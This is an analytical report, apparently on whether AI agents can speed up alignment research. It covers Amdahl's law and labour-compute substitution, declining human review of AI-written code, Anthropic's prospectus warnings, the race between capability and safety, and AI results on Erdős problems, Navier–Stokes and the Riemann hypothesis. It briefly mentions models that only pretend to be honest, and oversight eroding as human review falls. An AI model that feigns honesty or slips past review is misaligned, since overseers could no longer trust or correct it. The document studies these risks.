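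Duplicated work could be a bigger problem for AI than for people. Economists often allow for it by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.75, ten times as many researchers get 5.6 times as much done. The power would probably be lower for copies of one model, which may all choose the same approach. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays in which each extra essay by a person added more new ideas to the pool than each extra essay by AI. The gap widened as the researchers analysed more essays. Admissions essays are very different from alignment research, but models may also tend to return to the most likely idea when they propose experiments.

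Hao and colleagues found a milder version of this in science. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000 among 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier. But collectively, their work covered a narrower range of subjects. On a map that places papers about similar subjects close together, samples of papers that used AI spanned 4.63 per cent less than samples of other papers. Scientists' engagement with one another was also 22 per cent lower. The range of subjects probably narrowed because AI draws people to subjects that already have plenty of data.

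These findings don't show that AI caused the difference. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. Most of the papers used older forms of machine learning, not agents that choose their own experiments. The 4.63 per cent narrowing is also small compared with the threefold rise in output, so AI users may still cover more ground in total than they would have without AI.

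*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It links the use of AI in a paper to greater novelty and to more citations in both the short and the long term. The results depended a good deal on how researchers used AI, with high novelty and impact where they adapted it to their own field. The two studies can both be right, because thousands of papers can each apply a new method and still all address the same few problems. An alignment field full of agents might likewise produce many original ways to reduce failures that already have benchmarks, but few attempts to find failures that have none.

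It is harder to predict whether AI labour would produce a fixed canon. Chu and Evans attribute it to readers who can't keep up with new papers, but AI agents can. A company could have an agent read every new alignment paper in full and look for good ideas from unknown authors. But developers train models on existing writing, in which famous papers appear far more often than obscure ones, so an agent may favour the canon anyway. People could test for this by removing authors' names and citation counts from papers and checking whether a model's ratings change.

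New ideas would get harder for AI agents to find, just as they do for human researchers. If chips get harder to improve because engineers have already found the easy improvements, it doesn't matter who found them or how quickly. Agents that did ten years of alignment research in one year would also use up ten years' worth of easy ideas. Alignment may have more easy ideas left than chip design does, because few people have worked on it for long. Early returns to AI labour would then be unusually high, and a company that extrapolated from them would expect too much.

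Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry more about proxies for progress than about a shortage of ideas. Their *Could AI slow science?* (2025) starts from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of scientific papers grows exponentially while progress, by several measures, doesn't speed up. Universities and funders reward people for publishing, and AI makes publishing easier. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is slowing the traffic. They had earlier collected more than 600 papers in which scientists had misused machine learning and reported results that were too good, often because the model had already seen the answers.

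An individual scientist can therefore gain from AI while science as a whole slows down, because weak papers take up reviewers' time and mislead people who build on them. The argument is weaker for alignment research inside companies, where promotion depends less on publishing. AI agents don't need promotions, but developers who reward them for the number of benchmark improvements will recreate the incentive Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

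The drug industry's record suggests that better tests would do more to prevent this than more agents would. AI agents could help build such tests, and one that could tell an honest model from a model that only pretends to be honest would be among the most valuable things they could produce. But AI companies face the same incentives that led drug companies to neglect their laboratory models. A company that paid for a good test and published it would help its rivals as much as itself, while one that used its agents to raise scores on existing tests would have a better product to sell.

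## How much faster research gets when only some steps speed up

Agents speed up the research steps they are good at, while researchers still do the rest at their old pace. Those slower steps limit how much faster the whole job can go, however fast the agents become.

### The ceiling that slow steps set

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours: 80 for writing code and running experiments, and 20 for deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. If agents do the 80 hours of work a hundred times as fast, it takes 0.8 hours, and the whole project takes 20.8. The researcher finishes projects about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 5.

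If a share p of research time goes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the share of the original time that stays the same, and p/s is what the rest shrinks to. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, which also limits how much a program gains from extra processors. If p is 0.95 and s is 100, research goes 16.8 times as fast, with a ceiling of 20. If agents do 99 or 99.9 per cent of tasks, as Leike said they would have to, the ceiling is 100 or 1,000.

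The formula assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption with a model in which AI can do a share α of research tasks and people spend all their time on the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the amount of human labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one kind of work can replace another. When AI can do 80 per cent of tasks, the ceiling is the familiar 5 times L if σ is 0, meaning no task can replace any other, and 25 times L if σ is 0.5.

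The higher ceiling comes from using plentiful work to save scarce work. A researcher who can run only one experiment has to think hard about which to choose, but one who can easily run fifty can spend less time choosing. Leike similarly suggested that agents could make up for poor research taste by trying many things. How well this works depends on σ, which nobody has measured for alignment research.

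### When a scarce input caps progress

Agents add labour, but research also uses computing power, and economists describe the combination with a formula that has two inputs:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is labour, K is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

Take a = 0.5 and r = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5, and hold K at 1. With L = 1, output is 1. Raising L to 100 shrinks the labour term to 0.005 while the other term stays at 0.5, so output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. No amount of labour can push it past 2. Other elasticities give very different results with the same weights:

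| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments is below 1, the scarce input caps progress. A hundred researchers sharing a cluster that can run one experiment a week will choose that experiment very well, but they will still learn from only one a week. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no cap, because extra thought can keep replacing experiments, for example by rejecting bad ideas before anyone tests them.

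A cap also rises as the scarce input grows. If K doubles in the example, the cap rises from 2 to 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A field that already had all the labour it could use would therefore still speed up if it received a constant share of the new chips.

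But agents and experiments compete for those chips. If 1 per cent of a company's chips can run agents equal to its whole human staff, then in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the best split gives agents about 8 per cent of the chips and raises output only 1.67-fold. Beyond that share, moving more chips to agents loses more output from experiments than it adds from labour. Companies seem to be quickly giving agents a larger share of their chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

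### Can the ceiling move?

Optimists reply that p isn't fixed. OpenAI's agents, for example, finished far more of the longer tasks without help by autumn 2026 than they had in March. If agents take over more steps and p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the ceiling rises from 5 to 20. At 0.99, it reaches 100. The last few percentage points raise the ceiling by far the most, but they are probably also the hardest to gain, since developers will have automated the easier steps by then.

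People also put effort into speeding up the slowest steps. Amdahl's law already assumes that researchers spend their freed time on those steps, but it treats their speed as fixed. If reviewing results becomes the slow part, companies have a reason to hire reviewers, build better tools for them and train models to help.

Better design can replace some experiments too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a laboratory with enough spare computing power to repeat one full-size training run. If it can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 experiments instead of one. People already make such predictions to some extent, so this would help AI labour get round a shortage of computing power only if agents became better at it than people and kept improving.

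These gains may run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. In one example, a model's overall efficiency A depends on two algorithms whose computing requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both start at 2, A is 1. If AI then makes the second algorithm 100 times as efficient and leaves the first unchanged, A increases to 1.98 and then hardly rises until AI can help with the first as well. Some parts also have a natural limit. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

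In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that many researchers say agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, pay rose and computing power became much cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when pay rises 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies use about 2.58 per cent more computing power per employee. An elasticity that high would mean that labour can largely make up for scarce chips.

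They then accounted for the growth of AI models. Calculations got cheaper every year, but experiments near the size of the latest model got more expensive because that model kept growing. When they counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the equal weights used in the table, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output 35-fold under the estimate based on raw computing power, and not at all if the true value is zero.

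The data are too thin to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and the pay figures come partly from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs that year, though the two sources may define research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates. But if the ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one near zero.

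Both estimates use data on human labour only, so neither shows how well AI labour would substitute for chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, or at least to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, and only the companies can run it.

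Alignment research could fall near either end of this range. It would be close to the 2.58 case if work on small models gives reliable answers, and close to zero if it needs the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress can accelerate without any growth in human staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of a company's algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that keeping up the pace after each doubling takes about twice as much research effort. Without more staff or chips, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort to keep up the pace, or roughly 15 per cent per point. Progress accelerates if each point adds more than that, and the acceleration dies out if each point adds less.

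Cunningham and colleagues put the recent gain at no more than about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. They call the calculation rough and say the gain per point is probably rising. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them described the link between better AI models and faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of their model, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

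### More activity, fewer results

In software development, AI has sped up coding much more than it has increased the number of releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had conversational assistants, and by 180 per cent once they had agents that worked alone. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases than developers without AI. Quartz (2026) gives the rise in releases as 20 per cent, alongside 741 per cent more lines of code.

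If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall gain of 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Demirer and colleagues similarly explain the gap by pointing to later human steps that hold back the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well within the range where a scarce input limits total output. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. Counting releases may miss some output because each release may now contain more, but the lack of extra use suggests that bigger releases don't fully explain the gap.

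Companies can also keep up by dropping the slow step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance. The company was doing very well by the number of accepted changes, but that number doesn't show whether it was also accepting more mistakes.

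The same thing is happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts classed as "fleet operators", where the signs of automation are strongest, the share reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. An alignment team that did this would remove a bottleneck, but it would also lose the step it used to judge whether to believe its results.

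Anthropic's figures show the widest gap between growth in code output and the speed-up on tasks. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the amended share prospectus of 2 November, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's new code in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For about the same months, METR estimated that well-specified tasks were done about twice as fast. The two figures have different baselines, but no plausible adjustment would bring them close together.

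The prospectus warns that Anthropic could "imminently" reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its safety commitments. The warning is based on internal estimates and the company's expectations for future models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company has not found that any current model crosses the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. It also admits that it hasn't always noticed past accelerations immediately. Infobae explains that the data Anthropic uses to judge its pace arrive late. Anthropic could therefore pass the threshold months before it knew.

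Anthropic had little to gain from telling investors that its safety work might fall behind, and the warning is about a particular threshold that the company defined for itself. Prospectuses do list every risk that might later lead to a lawsuit, and CBS News quotes a specialist who calls such long lists common.

### Alignment has to gain on capability research

Even a large speed-up in alignment research would not be enough if research on making AI more capable sped up just as much. Carlsmith compares two levels of capability. The capability frontier is how capable the developer's best system is, and the safety range is how capable a system can be before the developer no longer knows how to make it safe. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range all the way to superintelligence, either by extending the range faster or by holding the frontier back.

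Suppose the frontier stands at 100 and rises 15 points a year, while the range extends to 110 and rises 10. The frontier leaves the range after two years. If AI doubles the pace of both kinds of research, it leaves after one year, and alignment researchers get the same amount done before then. To keep the frontier within the range for good, alignment research would need a speed-up factor at least 1.5 times that of capability research.

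By Amdahl's law, alignment research may get a smaller speedup than capability research. Suppose agents work 100 times as fast on 90 per cent of capability research but only 70 per cent of alignment research, because more of alignment is fuzzy. Capability research then goes 9.2 times as fast and alignment research 3.3 times. The frontier rises about 138 points a year and the range about 33, so the range's 10-point lead lasts five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which favours capability research.

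Alignment would advance faster than capability if capability research were the one held back. That could happen if improving the largest models takes full-size experiments that labour can't replace, while much alignment work gives good answers on smaller models. With the two shares reversed, the range would rise about 92 points a year and the frontier about 49, but nobody has measured either share.

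Which capabilities improve also matters. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, limited to work with easily checked results, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Alignment teams would then have more and better agents for running experiments but little new help with judgement. A narrow acceleration could still raise the danger, because models might become far better at easily checked tasks like finding security flaws.

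Carlsmith admits that the picture leaves out a lot. For example, it has only one developer, but several companies are now racing, and a careful one cannot protect anyone from a rival whose frontier has moved outside its range. Nobody can directly measure where the range ends, so a developer would probably learn that it had passed the edge when something went wrong.

The outcome depends partly on where the agents are put to work. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The company could raise that share several times over, which would speed up alignment research and slow frontier research at the same time. In its first public prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could advance "beyond our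 ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Associated Press, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News). But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same document as saying that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

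## What AI has done to long-open problems in mathematics and biology

Long-open problems in mathematics are a more direct test of AI labour than companies' productivity figures, because people outside the companies can check whether a problem has been solved. Biology offers a similar test, first in predicting protein shapes and then in the much slower work of developing drugs.

### How often conjectures fell before AI

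A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used a list of conjectures that the research group had found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. It recorded when each one was proposed and, if it had been settled, when. It included the conjectures that were still open by using a method from medical statistics, which counts patients who are alive when a trial ends as having survived at least that long. The share of conjectures still open fell along a smooth curve with a half-life of 117 years.

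On a curve of that shape, an old conjecture is as likely to be solved in any given year as a new one. The chance is 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 0.6 per cent, so a list of 68 open problems would yield about 0.4 solutions a year, or one every two and a half years.

AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort the figure, which holds only for conjectures remembered as notable. A problem that stood for a century is more likely to get a Wikipedia article than one settled in a year, so the half-life of ordinary conjectures is probably shorter. There are also far more mathematicians now than in 1900. But even if the true rate today were ten times as high, only about four of 68 problems would be solved each year.

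### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, where 652 of 1,217 were open in August 2026. They vary enormously in difficulty, and some had been forgotten. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

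By the summer of 2026 AI systems had settled several open problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that companies announced their successes and not their failures, so nobody knew the success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this complaint with a fixed test. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Every model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, and no human help or internet access.

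A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects any that does not follow. The organisers could therefore check answers to unsolved problems without asking experts to read each one.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, which ran the test, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solution, compared with roughly $10,000 in the fixed run.

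One of the five, a question from 1931, is probably the oldest that Erdős left open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

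The extra attempts also show how little repetition helped. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. On 56 others it failed in all 172 completed attempts. If each of those attempts had had even a 2 per cent chance of success, about three would have been expected to succeed, and the chance of all 172 failing would have been about 3 per cent. Running thousands more copies of the same model would probably have added a few solutions at great expense.

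A newer model did much better. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from a large release of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Solving a quarter of the list took no more than three months, compared with about 49 years at a half-life of 117 years.

The two sets are not strictly comparable. AI Impacts measured what the world's mathematicians did over calendar years, while the fixed run gave one model one attempt, so its 2 out of 68 is not a yearly rate. The count of 17 is closer to a yearly rate, but the list became a famous target as soon as Epoch AI published it, which may have raised the count. Selection probably has the opposite effect, because the Wikipedia sample includes conjectures that were resolved quickly, while Bloom's list contains only problems that had stayed open and were chosen for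 difficulty.

The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in May 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Still, the base rate implies about 0.1 solutions in three months, and none of these differences looks large enough to explain 17.

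### What the companies claimed and who has checked it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI says it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to OpenAI's account in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents working at once reached a proof after 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17.

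NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. In October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the machine check shows that the theorem is true but not that the paper people are trying to read is right.

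It is also unclear how much time AI saved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already working on a rival proof.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that claim solutions to hundreds of open problems or significant progress on them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that the company this time disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive mode. If each group addresses one problem, OpenAI is claiming a solution or significant progress on about 9 per cent of the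 problems it tried.

Many of the 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more. The others need human referees. OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its own advisory group had asked for such details. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that people should treat the claim that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can repeat it. His doubt is about how much labour the results took, and a proof that passes Lean's check is valid however OpenAI obtained it.

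Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show how much of it is new. After OpenAI published ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, and later corrected the claim.

OpenAI made three larger claims on 26 October. It said its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in every dimension, and had disproved a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It published the model's output on both so that experts could examine it. The third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The prize problem also requires a proof that the theory predicts no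 massless particles, which OpenAI did not claim to have.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November. They checked that about a million lines of Lean addressed the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

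Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. They had worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

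The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The volunteers confirmed four things:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Alpöge's code compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers.
- The theorem he proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
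- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute will consider a prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

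On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

| Result | Announced | Lean proof | Position in late November 2026 |
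|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Yes | Widely believed, but the paper and the Lean proof differ |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many of them | Epoch AI counts many as solutions to Erdős problems |
| Yang–Mills, first part | 26 October | Yes | Five physicists accept it; written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Yes | Lean specialists certify it; Clay still lists it as open |
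| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | 20 November | Incomplete | No outside check |

Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help, and expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with colleagues months before, and they are still checking it. If his proof holds, AI brought the solution forward only slightly. AI did make the result much quicker to check, since volunteers certified Alpöge's proof in a day.

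Nobody yet fully understands that proof, not even Alpöge, who wrote that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. Almost no mathematician doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would bring, so their work on it has only started. An engineer who needs to know only whether a theorem is true can already use the result.

### Proteins

The best-known success of AI in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins, came earlier. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen showed in the 1960s that the amino acid sequence could be enough to determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. For fifty years nobody could do this reliably, and biologists measured shapes in the laboratory, which could take months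 or years for a single protein.

From 1994, computational biologists tested their methods for predicting protein shapes in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers collected proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, gave entrants only the sequences, and compared their predictions with the measurements. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many amino acids a prediction places close to their true positions. Organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

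The best teams in the contest scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins until 2016. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold scored close to 60 on them in 2018. In 2020 the second version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

AlphaFold made much better use of two resources that older prediction methods had also had for years. One was the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive founded in 1971, which held about 170,000 measured structures by 2020. The other was CASP. Because the contest was blind, no team could overestimate its method for longer than two years, and the score measured almost exactly what biologists wanted to know.

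Experimental biologists did much of the work that made AlphaFold possible, spending half a century and billions of dollars building the archive of protein structures it was trained on. A comparable archive for alignment would hold many AI systems whose true aims somebody had established independently, and nobody knows how to build one.

AlphaFold also left many questions about proteins open. Many proteins have regions with no fixed shape, and the program gave confident predictions for only about 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. It predicts the finished shape without showing how the chain folds.

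### Drugs

Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help patients. Most candidate drugs fail because they don't help patients. At the start of 2026, more than five years after AlphaFold's success, regulators had not approved any drug with an AI-designed molecule.

A drug called zasocitinib had come closest. The American companies Nimbus and Schrödinger found it with physics-based simulations supplemented by machine learning, so whether it counts as designed by AI depends on the definition. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had worked against psoriasis, a skin disease, in two large final-stage trials, and planned to apply for approval. Zasocitinib blocks the same enzyme as a drug that regulators approved in 2022, so its target was not new.

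Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company says it went from target to candidate drug in 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could account for much of that difference, and the drug still needs larger and longer trials.

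Other candidates failed at the same stage as ordinary drugs. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo in 2023. Recursion dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

Analysts led by Madura Jayatunga at Boston Consulting Group counted the trial results up to 2023 for molecules that AI had helped to discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs in general. In the second phase, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, close to the usual rate. Only about ten molecules had reached that phase, so that figure is uncertain. But the pattern fits Scannell's expectation that AI would help mainly with chemistry.

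Improving the first phase alone is still useful. If 10 in 100 drugs normally reach the market, raising the first-phase pass rate from 50 to 85 per cent would increase that to 17, provided that the later pass rates stayed the same. Faster discovery matters less than it seems, because testing takes most of the time. If finding a candidate takes four years and testing it takes eight, cutting the first step to 18 months reduces the total from 12 years to 9.5, making the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

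AI has done best in medicine where it could skip steps in drug development. In February 2020, BenevolentAI researchers used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors already knew how safe the drug was, and hospitals had many patients who could join trials. American regulators authorized emergency use that November and gave full approval in 2022.

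### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Long-open problems were solved much faster once AI could propose answers and there was a quick, reliable way to reject the wrong ones. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs. For protein structures, researchers could check predictions against the measured structures in the Protein Data Bank and through CASP, a blind prediction contest. In drug research, only trials in patients can show whether a medicine works, and AI has barely changed the rate at which effective new medicines arrive.

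The Yang–Mills problem shows a second difference. OpenAI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that if there had been "ten Balabans" the work would have been finished by the 1990s. He saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only a lot of complication. If he is right, the half of the problem Balaban worked on stayed unsolved for thirty years for lack of researcher hours, which AI then supplied.

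Witten thinks the other half, the claim about massless particles, is far off because nobody has left a comparable starting point. He may be wrong, as Tao probably was about the Riemann hypothesis. But both halves are stated exactly enough for a Lean proof to settle them, so having a good way to check a proof is evidently not enough by itself to make a problem easy for AI.

Someone also has to find the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems people have already stated, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. Erdős and his colleagues had spent decades writing down their problems. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers could certify the proof in a day only because experts had already agreed, line by line, on how to state the hypothesis in Lean.

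Alignment researchers have stated some of their problems as precisely as mathematicians state conjectures, but not the problem of making a system safe when it is more capable than its examiners. Even an AI that could prove any theorem would still need a precise statement of that problem.

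## Whether people can check what AI researchers produce

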